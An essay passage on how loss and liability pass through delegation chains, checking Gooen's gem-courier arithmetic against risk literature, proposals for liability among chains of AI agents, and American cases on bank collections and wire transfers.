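# How Risk Passes Down a Delegation Chain

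## Delegation chains and how their risk is counted

A delegation chain forms when someone accepts a task and then hands some or all of it to somebody else. A homeowner hires a builder, who hires an electrician. A retailer orders shirts from a supplier, who sends the sewing to a workshop the retailer has never heard of. Such chains are found in construction, freight, manufacturing, finance and software, and in every case someone has to bear the loss if the person at the far end does the job badly. Who bears it is not always obvious, because the homeowner has a contract with the builder but usually has none with the electrician.

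A chain with one link illustrates most of the terms. Alice has sold a gem for $1,000 and pays Bob, a courier, $50 to deliver it to the buyer. Alice is the principal because she hands over the task, Bob is the delegate because he accepts it, and the relation between them is a link. Bob is also the performer, the party at the end of the chain who does the work, because he carries the gem himself. If he loses it, Alice has a right under their contract to claim compensation from him, which is called her recourse. Under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, which becomes important only when a third person joins the chain.

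Ozzie Gooen made up Alice, Bob and the gem for *Delegation Accounting*, part of a large online work called the Delegation Risk Framework. The Foresight Institute's profile page, *Ozzie Gooen*, connects him with the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on forecasting. He aims to put a price on delegating anything to anyone. He mainly has AI systems in mind, but the framework's *Introduction* applies the same arithmetic to employees, suppliers and government agencies.

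The percentages below are not data about a real courier. Gooen explains in *About This Site* that he produced the site's roughly 100,000 words in a few days with substantial help from the language model Claude, that specialists have not closely reviewed most of the text, and that the formulas and figures are "illustrative, not validated". The percentages are still useful because anyone can check the sums, some of which are wrong.

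### The price of one delivery

The method is ordinary expected value. List the ways the delegation can go wrong, multiply the probability of each by the damage it would do, and add up the products:

expected loss = sum of (probability × damage)

Gooen gives Bob two ways to fail.

| What goes wrong | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob loses the gem | 2% | $1,000 | $20 |
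| Bob steals the gem | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| Either | 3% | $1,000 | $30 |

Bob cannot both lose and steal a gem on the same trip, so the probabilities of loss and theft add. Alice expects $1,000 from the buyer, pays Bob $50 and allows $30 for the risk of loss or theft, so she expects to net $920. With a courier who never failed, she would expect to net $950.

The $920 figure is correct only if Alice pays the fee whether or not Bob succeeds. When calculating Bob's payoff, however, Gooen has him collect the fee only if he succeeds. On those terms, Alice keeps her $50 whenever the gem goes missing, and her expected value is 97% of $950, or $921.50. The difference is trivial here, but Alice's expected value depends on the terms she and Bob agreed as well as on Bob's reliability.

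If Bob attempts the delivery, he earns $50 and runs a 2% risk of a $1,000 penalty for losing the gem. That risk has an expected cost of $20, so he expects to gain $30. If he steals the gem, he has something worth $1,000 but faces an 80% chance of a $2,000 penalty. That risk has an expected cost of $1,600, so he expects to lose $600. Bob therefore delivers, and he would expect to do better by stealing only if he put the chance of getting caught below 48.5%.

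This seems slightly inconsistent with the 1% chance of theft on Alice's list, because a Bob who does these sums and believes the 80% figure never steals. The 1% must represent Alice's doubt about which kind of Bob she has hired. He might think nobody is looking, or he might have no money to pay a penalty. Lawyers call the second kind of Bob judgment-proof because he has too few assets to pay the damages he owes. If he has only $20, the threat of a $2,000 penalty doesn't deter him.

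The total also depends on how many possible failures Alice lists. In *A Walk-Through*, Gooen has Bob carry $1,000 in cash and adds a 5% chance of a delay that costs Alice $200 and a 0.5% chance that Bob hands over only part of the money, at a cost of $500. The expected loss rises from $30 to $42.50 because Alice has counted more possible failures, even though Bob is no less reliable than before. There may be others she has not thought of.

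### What the average leaves out

Alice will almost certainly clear $950, but in three cases out of a hundred she will lose the gem, so she will never receive the expected $920. Gooen puts her worst case at a loss of $1,000, though it is $1,050 if she owes Bob his fee regardless. The $30 expected loss doesn't show how large that worst case is. A sensible jeweller would treat a 3% chance of losing $1,000, a certain loss of $30 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $3 million differently, even though all three have the same expected loss.

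In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) called it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates rare, heavy damage with frequent, light damage. They instead defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario (what can go wrong), its probability and the damage it would cause. They also proposed a catch-all entry, with its own probability, for scenarios that nobody has listed.

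An analyst can use the triplets to draw a curve that gives, for every amount of money, the probability of losing at least that much. Alice's curve is a single step, at 3% for any amount up to $1,000 and zero above that. It shows the maximum loss, which the $30 figure leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of curves rather than one, because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities. Gooen acknowledges this problem with his own kind of figure in *Estimates Registry*, where he warns that a bare "probability = 2%" understates the uncertainty.

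Banks face the same gap between the average year and a bad one. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, explains that some borrowers always default, so banks treat the expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest rates and provisions. They hold capital against losses above that level, but not enough to survive the loss of every loan in one year, which the Committee considered so unlikely that holding capital against it would be wasteful. The Bank for International Settlements still separates expected from unexpected losses in the 2026 text of its rules.

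A bank can rely on averages because it has many loans, but Alice has only one gem. If she instead sent out 1,000 gems a year, each with a different courier, and the couriers failed independently, her expected loss would be $30,000, and in about 19 years out of 20 her actual loss would fall between roughly $19,000 and $41,000. If all 1,000 gems went in one van with a 3% chance of vanishing, her expected loss would still be $30,000, but she would lose nothing in most years and $1 million in a bad one. An event that makes several jobs, or several links, fail together is called a common cause, and it can ruin the principal even when it doesn't change the expected loss.

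### Gross and net exposure

Alice's $30 also excludes any compensation she could recover. Gross exposure is the expected loss from a delegate's failure before compensation. Net exposure is the expected loss a party is left with after paying compensation to the party above it and recovering compensation from the party below.

Alice's gross exposure is the $30. Suppose that Bob's $1,000 penalty for losing the gem goes to her, that he can pay it, and that she recovers nothing from a thief. A lost gem then costs her nothing, so her recourse is worth $20 and her net exposure is $10, all of it from theft. Bob now carries the other $20. If he can pay only $400, her recourse is worth $8 and her net exposure rises to $22, even though Bob is as careful as before.

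Gooen's balance sheets list the $20 for a lost gem twice, once against Alice and once against Bob. This is harmless if the reader treats Alice's figure as gross, before any compensation, and doesn't add the two together. Adding them would count the same loss twice, because compensation only moves a loss from one person to another.

Bankers include recovery in the formula. The Basel Committee calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of default by the amount outstanding, which it calls the "exposure", and by the share of that amount the bank will not get back. With a 3% chance of failure, an exposure of the full $1,000 and no recovery, the expected loss is again Alice's $30.

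Gooen uses "exposure" in other ways. In his *Glossary*, it means the whole list of possible harms, and "gross" and "net" mean before and after precautions such as locks and checks. In *Exposure Cascade*, it means a budget of expected harm that a board of directors divides down the ranks. In the sense defined above, gross and net exposure differ only by compensation.

### A manager between Alice and Bob

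As Alice's business grows, she stops dealing with couriers directly. She gives the next gem to Xavier, a manager, who hires Bob. The chain now has two links. Xavier is Alice's delegate and Bob's principal, and because he passes the task on, he is an intermediary. He charges Alice $100 and pays Bob $50. The remaining $50 has to cover his trouble and whatever risk he has taken on. Bob is still the performer, and the gem makes the same trip with the same 3% chance of never arriving, but Alice's position has changed in several ways.

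The gem's owner can no longer sue Bob for breaking his promise to deliver it, because he made that promise to Xavier. Under the rule of privity, she has a contract claim only against Xavier, who has his own claim against Bob. An owner may have other kinds of claims, most obviously against a thief who is holding her property. For an ordinary failed delivery, though, compensation has to pass back up the chain one link at a time, and it stops at the first person who cannot or will not pay.

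Adding an intermediary also makes the work harder to monitor. In the cash version of Gooen's example, Alice uses a locked bag that only the recipient can open, which cuts the expected loss from $42.50 to $31. She then adds a GPS tracker so that she can step in if the bag leaves its route. Gooen puts the resulting expected loss at $16.50, although his own entries add up to $15.50. Alice can still lock the bag before she gives it to Xavier, but Xavier, not Alice, is in a position to notice whether the courier is sober or is carrying forty other parcels. She must also pass any rules for the courier through Xavier and depend on him to enforce them.

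Alice did not choose the courier either. She picked Xavier, who may pick Bob or somebody else, and in Gooen's telling she neither knows nor cares whom he uses. Kaplan and Garrick give a reason for unease when they remark that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have said there was no danger in reaching into his mailbox, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Alice's 3% was her estimate for Bob. If Xavier is busy and sends a stranger who fails one time in ten, the expected loss on the gem is $100, but Alice still believes it is $30.

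### Where the disagreement lies

Views differ on how much of the risk between Xavier and Bob still belongs to Alice. One view is that she bears only the risk of dealing with Xavier, who owes her the gem or its value and bears the risk of relying on Bob. A second is that she bears the risk of every link, because a failure anywhere in the chain can leave her without the gem. A third is that the law should hold Alice, as the first principal, responsible for the whole chain, including for harm to outsiders.

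Gooen's framework contains the first two of these. *Delegation Accounting* moves Alice's exposure from Bob to Xavier. The *Glossary* entry on "risk inheritance" has a principal take on the possible harms of its delegate's delegate, and *Risk Inheritance Algorithms* offers several competing rules for calculating them. The conflict is partly about gross and net exposure. Bob's failures belong in Alice's gross exposure, but they can drop out of her net exposure if Xavier covers every loss.

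Whether Xavier can pay depends on how much money he has. If he has $200 and no insurance or bond, Alice can recover only $200 of her $1,000 claim, and she loses the other $800 regardless of the contract's terms.

The effect of leaving the risk with Xavier also depends on whether it makes him careful. If the prospect of owing Alice $1,000 leads him to choose better couriers and check on them, fewer gems go missing. If it doesn't, the arrangement only decides who pays for the same number of lost gems. The case for making Alice answer for the chain depends on a similar guess, that a principal who has to pay will hire better managers and ask them harder questions.

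The remaining dispute is over whether Alice needs to know who does the work. If Xavier can pay and takes care, she may not need Bob's name. But if she hires three managers to spread her risk, she might never learn that all three use Bob.

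## The view that exposure stops at the immediate delegate

On the first view, Alice is exposed only to Xavier, because he promised her a delivered gem. If the gem goes missing, he has broken that promise whether he lost it himself or hired somebody who did. Likewise, everyone else who delegates is exposed only to the person they delegated to directly.

Gooen works this out in *Delegation Accounting* with a balance sheet for each of the three.

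| | Alice | Xavier | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in | $1,000 | $100 | $50 |
| Fee paid out | $100 | $50 | none |
| Exposure | $33, to Xavier | $30, to Bob | $20, to accidents |
| Left over | $867 | $20 | $30 |

Xavier has $50 left after paying Bob. There is a 3% chance that Bob fails and leaves Xavier owing Alice $1,000, which is an expected loss of $30, so Xavier expects to keep $20. Bob's sheet is the same as when he worked for Alice directly, and he has no reason to care whether the gem belongs to his customer or to his customer's customer.

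### Why Alice's figure goes up

Gooen concludes that the exposure moves from Alice to Xavier when Xavier accepts the job. But Alice's exposure was $30 when she hired Bob herself, and it is now $33. If Xavier had taken on her risk, her exposure should have fallen.

Gooen labels the $33 "Xavier fails or steals" and doesn't show how he arrived at it. Later on the same page he puts the estimate for the whole chain back at $30. The $33 seems likely to cover every way the gem can fail to arrive, with $30 for Bob, as before, and another $3 for the added risk that Xavier steals it. The label would also fit a Xavier who himself steals one gem in thirty, but Alice would be foolish to use him.

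To calculate net exposure from gross exposure, we need to know who compensates whom, and Gooen specifies only part of this. In his example, Bob pays a $1,000 penalty for a lost gem, and Xavier owes Alice for any failure of Bob's. Suppose also that Bob's penalty goes to Xavier, that Xavier recovers nothing from a thief, and that nobody compensates Alice if Xavier himself fails her.

| What goes wrong | Expected loss | Who ends up bearing it |
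|---|---|---|
| Bob loses the gem | $20 | Bob |
| Bob steals the gem | $10 | Xavier |
| Xavier fails or steals | $3 | Alice |
| Total | $33 | |

The net exposures are then $20 for Bob, $10 for Xavier and $3 for Alice. They add up to $33, the expected loss on one gem. Gooen's three figures add up to $83 because a gem that Bob loses appears on all three sheets and one that he steals appears on two.

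This split is a reconstruction, not Gooen's own, and other terms would divide the $33 differently. If Bob had no money, Xavier would bear $30 and Alice $3. If neither Bob nor Xavier could pay, Alice would bear the whole $33. The reconstruction explains how exposure can move to Xavier while Alice's figure rises. Her gross exposure rises by $3 because one more person handles the gem, but her net exposure falls from $10 to $3 because Xavier now pays for Bob's thefts, leaving only Xavier as a risk to her.

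### What Xavier has to add

Net figures also let us ask whether hiring Xavier was a good idea. The sums below use the same terms and, like Gooen's sheets, deduct every fee in full. They count a stolen gem as a loss and ignore the thief's gain.

| | Without Xavier | With Xavier |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $940 | $897 |
| Xavier | none | $40 |
| Bob | $30 | $30 |
| All together | $970 | $967 |

Xavier keeps $40 here instead of Gooen's $20 because Bob reimburses him for lost gems. Together, the three are $3 worse off than Alice and Bob were without him. This loss comes entirely from the extra chance of losing the gem, since the fees only move money among them. The group gains from including Xavier only if he adds more than $3 plus whatever else he could have earned that afternoon.

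Alice needs more from Xavier, because she pays his fee. With him she pays $50 more in fees and sheds $7 of exposure, which leaves her $43 worse off. Her net exposure was only $10 to begin with, so even if Xavier never failed, taking on her risk wouldn't justify the extra $50. He also has to save her work or find her better couriers. The $43 may be worth paying if Alice would otherwise spend a morning looking for a courier and an afternoon worrying about him, or if she has no contacts in the trade. Suppose that on her own she would hire a stranger who fails one time in ten and has no money to compensate her. She would then expect to net $850, and hiring Xavier instead would leave her $47 better off on average.

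Alice could buy insurance separately. In Gooen's example, an insurer named Carol offers to cover Bob's failures for $40, which leaves Alice with $910 and no exposure, $13 more than she nets with Xavier. Carol could charge even less if she recovered the price of lost gems from Bob, as Xavier does. An intermediary who answers for his couriers both manages them and insures against their failures, so Alice should use Xavier only if she values his management at $13 or more.

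### Dividing a budget

Net amounts also add up in *Exposure Cascade*, where a board of directors decides to accept $5 million of expected harm from everything its company delegates. Each level keeps part of that allowance for its own decisions and passes the rest down.

| Level | Receives | Hands down | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | $5.0m | $4.5m | $0.5m |
| Chief executive | $4.5m | $3.0m | $1.5m |
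| 5 executives | $3.0m | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| 20 managers | $1.0m | $0.6m | $0.4m |
| 200 employees | $0.6m | none | $0.6m |

The amounts in the last column add up to $5 million. The amounts received add up to $14.1 million, because the employees' $600,000 appears in every row. The comparison with the gem is not exact, since a chief executive doesn't collect damages from a manager who uses up his allowance. Each level keeps a share of a limit, whereas Alice's $3 is what remains after compensation.

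Gooen overlooks the $5 million total in one of his examples. After a compliance incident, the board cuts each employee's allowance from $3,000 to $1,000, and he records a 67% reduction in risk. In his stricter version of the company, the five levels keep $1 million, $2 million, $1.5 million, $300,000 and $200,000, which still adds up to $5 million. The cut moved two-thirds of the employees' share to the people above them. The company may be safer if senior people make fewer mistakes, but its budget still allows the same total harm.

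A board can check the limits it sets on expected losses by adding them up, but it can't rely on this for other measures of risk, such as losses in a bad year. The FAIR Institute's *How to Delegate Risk* gives the example of a chief information officer with two data centres. The director of the main centre is 90% confident that its losses for the year will be $2 million or less, and the director of the backup centre is 90% confident of $1 million or less. The officer can be 90% confident that combined losses will be $2.5 million or less, rather than the $3 million total of their two figures, because the two centres rarely have a bad year together. A common cause, such as a software fault that took down both, would move the combined figure back towards $3 million.

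In the same article, the boss remains accountable for everything her subordinates do with the risk she passes down. So within one organisation, a boss who hands part of the budget to a manager is still exposed to what happens below that manager. The one-link view fits better when the parties are separate businesses and the delegate has sold a result.

### The case for looking one link down

The best argument for the view is that Xavier is better placed than Alice to judge Bob. He sees Bob every week, knows how many parcels Bob has lost and can stop using him tomorrow. Alice could only guess at the risk Bob poses, but she knows how often Xavier's gems have arrived and whether he paid when they didn't. That record already reflects his choice of couriers, so she can estimate the risk of relying on Xavier without a separate estimate for anyone he hires.

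The saving grows with the size of the job. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder, who hires five subcontractors, each of whom hires five more. The homeowner is a party to only one of the 31 contracts. To price the risk of the whole job, she would have to judge tilers and roofers she has never met, on terms she has never seen. Under the one-link rule, she prices only the risk of hiring the builder. The builder does the same for five firms he works with regularly, and each firm does it for its own five subcontractors. Each link is then assessed by someone with first-hand knowledge who has at most five to assess.

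Specialists can also carry the risk more easily because, like banks, they can rely on averages. If Xavier handles 1,000 gems a year for different owners, he should expect about ten thefts, costing him $10,000. If the thefts are independent, there will rarely be more than sixteen. He has $50,000 left after paying his couriers, so even sixteen thefts would take only about a third of it. Moving the risk to him is worthwhile even though it prevents no thefts.

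This view is based on the idea that Alice can leave Xavier to deal with Bob as long as Xavier pays when Bob fails. Privity often leads to the same conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Gooen doesn't follow the rule consistently. When Alice asks Carol to insure a bigger business with three layers of management, Carol wants to see the organisation chart. She gives the business a "complexity score", with two points for each layer and more for shared vehicles and informal reporting lines. A higher score widens the margin of error around the expected loss. For a single courier, Gooen puts the margin at 20%, so an expected loss of $30 could be from $24 to $36. With Xavier in between, the margin is 50%, or $15 to $45. Alice's larger business scores 20, and Carol quotes a premium of $45,000 against an expected loss of $5,000.

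Gooen's points and percentages are invented, but Carol's question is reasonable for someone about to promise to pay. On a strict one-link view, she should care only whether Alice's immediate delegates are reliable or able to pay. She asks about the lower layers because she isn't sure they are. An experienced insurer would presumably want to know the same about Xavier before relying on his promise.

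### Limiting the loss without estimating it

All of these calculations need probabilities, and Alice may not have any she trusts. Credit networks use a version of the one-link rule that doesn't need them. Each member decides how much it is prepared to lose to each neighbour, and deals with strangers only through neighbours. DeFigueiredo and Barr (2005), in *TrustDavis*, proposed such a system for online trading, in which people with existing relationships insure one another against fraud. They claim that an honest member can cap its losses to any group of conspirators by following a simple strategy.

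An example with Alice, Xavier and Bob shows how such a cap can work. Alice will let Xavier owe her up to $1,000, counting anything of hers that he is holding. Xavier will let Bob owe him up to $400. Alice has never met Bob and gives him no credit. She wants to send a watch worth $400.

If Bob loses the watch, he owes Xavier $400 and Xavier owes Alice $400. If Bob disappears, Xavier still owes Alice the money and loses the $400 he had decided to risk on Bob. If Xavier and Bob are colluding and both disappear, Alice loses the watch. They might instead earn her trust and wait for more valuables, but she stops handing things over once she has $1,000 at risk with Xavier. Xavier gains nothing by inventing fifty more couriers, because whatever he gives them counts toward the same $1,000.

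Alice has thus capped her loss without estimating how honest Bob or even Xavier is. But the limits also block good business. Alice can't send her $1,000 gem with full cover by this route, because Xavier will answer for Bob only up to $400. The smallest limit in a single chain determines the largest job it can fully cover. *Liquidity in Credit Networks: A Little Trust Goes a Long Way* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) studies how well payments can keep moving under such limits, and its subtitle suggests optimism.

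Some evidence suggests that people do lend along these lines. *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) defines the trust between two people in a network as the largest amount one can borrow from the other. Friendships serve as collateral, because a borrower who doesn't repay stands to lose them. Indirect connections count too, so a person can borrow from a stranger because they have a friend in common. In data from Peru, this measure predicted informal borrowing.

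Karlan and colleagues' work on loans between acquaintances bears on delegation chains, although a loan is simpler than a subcontract because both sides can see whether the borrower has repaid. They find that dense networks, in which people share many connections, create enough trust for dealing in valuable assets, while loose networks are better for small favours such as passing on information. A chain of near-strangers might therefore be adequate for relaying a rumour about gem prices but not for delivering the gem. The paper also looks at job recommendations, where strong ties between the employer and the recommender reduce the employer's uncertainty about the candidate. Alice's history with Xavier similarly lets her accept a courier she can't assess.

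The cap fails if a delegate can do more damage than the value of what it holds. In Gooen's *Delegation Accounting*, Alice gives Bob a key to her office. If Bob notices only the gems, the key adds about $10 to her exposure. If he understands the trade, he might photograph her client list and sell it to a competitor for $15,000, and Gooen puts the added exposure at $5,000 or more. If Xavier has the key and lends it to Bob, Alice's $1,000 limit on what Xavier may owe her no longer caps what she can lose, because she assumed that Xavier could lose only what she had counted.

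### Proposals for chains of AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence and can hand parts of a task to other agents. Three proposals from 2026 would make each agent responsible for the agents it hires. None reports a trial in which agents with real money at stake followed the rule.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), comes closest to Gooen's three balance sheets. It describes a chain in which agent A hires B, and B hires C. A has no contract with C, so if C's work causes A a loss, A claims from B, and B then claims from C. Longer chains repeat this step, which makes liability recursive. B can't escape liability by blaming C, because B accepted responsibility for the whole task. B also checks C's work and sends A a signed report.

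Before starting, an agent would put a deposit into escrow, where neither side can withdraw it. If the agent's customer disputes the result in time, the customer would put up a matching deposit, and a panel of people or other agents would settle any dispute that software can't. The deposit gives the agent something to lose even if it has no other assets, but it may not cover all the damage.

Recursive liability becomes awkward when the chain is long and a human user at the top cannot realistically follow it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. Xavier would be such a firebreak if, before hiring Bob, he had to either guarantee the gem himself or ring Alice to ask. Either way, Alice would know her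 exposure before the gem left his office.

Both choices have drawbacks. An agent that guarantees everything below it will want to be paid, as Xavier was. An agent that keeps stopping to ask will wear out the person it asks, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. They also warn against adding a human expert to the chain merely to take the blame, with no real control over the outcome. Any rule that lets a principal stop at the next link carries that danger, because the next link may be there mainly to be liable.

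They also have a partial answer to the problem of the office key. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. Xavier could send Bob to a delivery room without lending him the key to the filing cabinets. This limits the loss more than a credit limit on Xavier could, because it restricts what Bob can reach.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, are more concerned with establishing who failed. RAILS is a proposed system for deciding, before a payment becomes final, whether an agent did what it agreed to do. Every time an agent passes on work, it and the agent it hires sign a new record of the task, the acceptable result and the evidence required. The system then judges each link against its own record. An agent's reliability history reflects both its own work and its choice of whom to hire.

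In one example, a logistics agent has orders to book freight below a certain fee. It hires a broker, the broker hires a carrier, and the carrier reserves a port slot above the limit. The port has done nothing wrong, and the booking is practically irreversible. Separate records would help locate the mistake. If the carrier's agreement included the fee limit, the carrier broke it. If the broker agreed to the limit but left it out when hiring the carrier, the carrier did what it promised and the broker is at fault. If the logistics agent never told the broker about the limit, the logistics agent is at fault.

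Identifying who is at fault doesn't secure payment, however. RAILS would decide how much of an agent's deposit to forfeit, but other systems would hold and transfer the funds. Its main formal guarantee is only that no significant payment will go through on evidence weaker than the parties agreed to accept. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from their definitions and that a judgment based on good evidence can still be wrong.

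Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, adopts the one-link rule but doesn't rely on it alone. In his scheme, agents are tested on how well they follow constraints, resist false information and respond to ethical pressure. The results place them in tiers, and higher tiers allow larger contracts. An agent that delegates is liable for any violation by the agent it hires, which Baxi expects to make it choose carefully. But the hired agent must also have passed the tests required for the task, and a chain may take on only work that its lowest-ranked member is allowed to do. If Xavier is in the fourth tier and Bob in the second, they can accept only second-tier jobs, even if Xavier offers to pay for any damage Bob causes.

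That condition removes much of the convenience of looking one link down, since somebody has to know every agent's tier, but it offers some protection when an intermediary's promise proves worthless. Baxi also caps the total penalties an agent can face at any time, with a lower cap for a lower tier. He proves that the cap holds under his assumptions and says that the scheme still needs simulations or a pilot. Because of the cap, an agent may owe less than the damage it does. Baxi leaves to later work the choice of how to make agents pay.

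## Laws that confine a claim to the next party in the chain

Courts have long decided who answers for whom in a chain of delegates, and the results often resemble the one-link view. Under that view, Alice can claim only from Xavier, and Xavier has to answer for Bob. The law doesn't always include both rules. If a court applied only the first, Alice would have no claim on anybody when Xavier had chosen Bob carefully and Bob lost the gem.

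### Agents who appoint other agents

The second part appears in section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. Its Restatements aren't statutes, but American courts often follow them.

An agent is someone who has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and under her control. An agent with authority to do so may appoint a subagent to do some of the work, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If Xavier is Alice's agent and Bob is his subagent, Xavier can't excuse himself by proving that Bob, not he, was careless.

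The rule leaves Alice with recourse against Bob, because a subagent is also the principal's agent and owes her an agent's duties. These include not using her confidential information for his own purposes. If Bob photographed her client list and sold it, Alice would have a complaint against both him and Xavier, whereas a strict one-link view would limit her to Xavier.

However, the definition is slightly circular, because it defines a subagent as someone for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible. Xavier can still argue that Bob was never his subagent. He could say that Alice asked him to find her a courier, he found a good one, and Bob has been working for Alice ever since. American banks made this argument for much of the nineteenth century.

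### Collecting money in another city

A bank in Pittsburgh that wanted to collect a debt in Newark had to send the paperwork to someone who could request payment, usually another bank, known as its correspondent. State courts disagreed about who should bear the loss if the correspondent mishandled the collection. Under the New York rule, the first bank was responsible to its customer for every bank used along the way. Under the Massachusetts rule, it was responsible only for choosing the next bank carefully and instructing it properly, and the customer bore the rest of the risk.

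The U.S. Supreme Court considered the two rules in 1884 in *Exchange Nat. Bank v. Third Nat. Bank*. In 1875, the Exchange National Bank of Pittsburgh had bought eleven drafts (written orders to pay, such as cheques) from a local firm, Rogers & Burchfield. The drafts were payable after four months and addressed to "Walter M. Conger, Sec'y Newark Tea Tray Co." The firm said they were for iron it had shipped to the Newark Tea Tray Company.

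Exchange sent the drafts to the Third National Bank in New York, which sent them to a bank in Newark. The Newark bank was supposed to get the company to accept them, which would have bound the company to pay. Conger told the bank's cashier that he wouldn't accept them as the company's secretary. He signed all but one in his own name, and the bank took his signature without telling Exchange. Exchange found out in October, after the first draft had fallen due. Rogers & Burchfield had been in good credit when it sold the drafts, and with prompt notice Exchange could have demanded its money at once. By October the firm was insolvent, and nobody ever paid the drafts.

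Third National argued that it had picked a competent correspondent and that the Newark bank was working for Exchange. By the Supreme Court's list, courts in eight states would have agreed, while courts in five followed New York. The eight reasoned that a customer knows his bank has no clerks in distant cities and so has implicitly agreed to its use of someone who does. They also thought a bank earned too little from collecting a draft for anyone to infer that it had promised to cover a stranger's mistakes.

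The figures in *Streissguth v. National German-American Bank* support that second reason. The charge for collecting a draft was 52 cents. On a $1,000 draft, that would cover the risk only if correspondents lost fewer than one draft in about 1,900. The bank had chosen its correspondent with ordinary care, and the correspondent kept the 52 cents. When the correspondent collected the money and never handed it over, the court still made the bank pay the full draft with interest.

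The Supreme Court also sided with New York. Justice Blatchford wrote that a bank in this position undertakes "to do the thing, and not merely to procure it to be done", and that its profit from the customer's business as a whole was enough payment. The customer knows nothing about the correspondents and can only assume that the bank will use proper ones. Blatchford also noted that applying only half of the one-link view would leave Exchange with no remedy, because an earlier decision suggested that it couldn't sue the Newark bank directly and Third National wouldn't be liable either. He sent the case back for a new trial because the trial court hadn't determined the size of the loss.

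He relied partly on an older House of Lords case with a longer chain. Bankers in Edinburgh had agreed to collect a bill in Calcutta. They sent it to a London firm, which forwarded it to a firm in Calcutta. The Calcutta firm received the money and then failed. The Lords made the Edinburgh bankers bear the loss because their customer had no privity with the firm that had failed.

The New York rule was a default that applied when the parties had agreed nothing else. Blatchford accepted that a bank could agree in advance just to forward the draft, and would then be responsible only for acting in good faith and choosing its correspondent sensibly.

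State legislatures later chose the other default. Under section 4-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states enact with local changes, a bank that uses ordinary care in sending an item on isn't liable for another bank's insolvency, mistakes or misconduct. The official comment, printed with the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Responsibility for collection or return; when action timely*, names both rules and adopts the Massachusetts one. New York itself now has the same provision, in the New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Responsibility for Collection; When Action Seasonable*.

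The comment doesn't explain the choice, but it does mention "production line" operations in which banks move items along within a day or two, and this is probably part of the reason. A bank that forwards thousands of cheques a day for very little money is badly placed to insure each one against the failure of every bank on its route.

The first bank still has to use care, and it can't disclaim that duty. If it carelessly chooses a bad correspondent, it owes the amount of the item minus whatever nobody could have collected anyway, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Responsibility for collection or return; when action timely*. If somebody with only $300 and no prospect of more wrote a $1,000 cheque, the bank would owe $300.

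Suppose instead that the first bank chooses well, but the correspondent still has a 1% chance of losing a $1,000 cheque. Under the New York rule, the bank bears the $10 expected loss, less anything it could recover from the correspondent. Under the Massachusetts rule, the customer bears it, but he can claim directly from the correspondent because it counts as his agent.

### Refunds for a failed wire transfer

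The same Code treats wire transfers differently. Its Article 4A, which covers electronic transfers between businesses, contains what the drafters call a "money-back guarantee". If the money never reaches the payee's bank, each sender is entitled to a refund, with interest, from the bank it paid. The first bank must refund its customer even if a bank further along made the mistake, and must then recover its own money from that bank. This is much closer to the New York rule, and the customer can't sign away the right to a refund.

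The guarantee also limits whom the customer can pursue, as a trading company discovered in the Second Circuit's *Grain Traders, Inc. v. Citibank, N.A.* (1998). On 22 December 1994, Grain Traders told its bank, Banco de Credito Nacional (BCN), to send $310,000 to Claudio Goidanich Kraemer. The money was to travel through three more banks:

Grain Traders → BCN → Citibank → Banque du Credit et Investissement (BCIL) → Banco Extrader → Kraemer

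BCN did its part, and Citibank took $310,000 from BCN's account, credited BCIL's and told BCIL to pass the money on. Six days later, according to an affidavit from Kraemer cited in *Grain Traders, Inc. v. Citibank, NA* (S.D.N.Y. 1997), the Argentine government ordered Extrader to stop making payments. The same day, BCN asked Citibank for the money back. Citibank eventually refused, saying BCIL no longer had enough in its account. BCIL, a Bahamian bank, stopped paying its own debts in January. Kraemer apparently never received any of the money.

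BCIL was overdrawn at Citibank, and Grain Traders claimed that Citibank had frozen BCIL's account before crediting the $310,000 to it. If so, the money had only reduced BCIL's debt to Citibank. Grain Traders sued Citibank for a refund.

The appeal judges held that Grain Traders had sued the wrong bank. It had paid BCN, so it could seek a refund only from BCN, and BCN could seek one from Citibank. The rule applied even if Citibank had behaved badly. Grain Traders also couldn't avoid the rule by accusing Citibank of wrongfully taking its property, because that claim would have given it the direct refund that Article 4A denied.

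The judges thought that letting a customer skip a bank would leave everyone less certain of what they owed and to whom. Citibank might also have to pay the same $310,000 twice, once to Grain Traders and once to BCN. A court could prevent that by bringing all the parties into one case, but with banks in several countries this would be slow and might not work. The judges also worried that intermediary banks would have to investigate the finances and dealings of strangers, which would make transfers slower and more expensive.

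BCN eventually assigned its rights against Citibank to Grain Traders, which might have solved the problem. But it did so about five weeks after Citibank had asked for judgment, and Grain Traders never applied to amend its complaint. The courts refused to consider the assignment.

Privity also limits claims in the other direction. The New York Appellate Digest (2016) summarises a case in which a federal order blocked a transfer at an intermediary bank. When the government lifted the order, the intermediary returned the money to the originator's bank, and the intended recipient sued. The court held that the intermediary owed the recipient nothing.

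### When the customer chose the bank that failed

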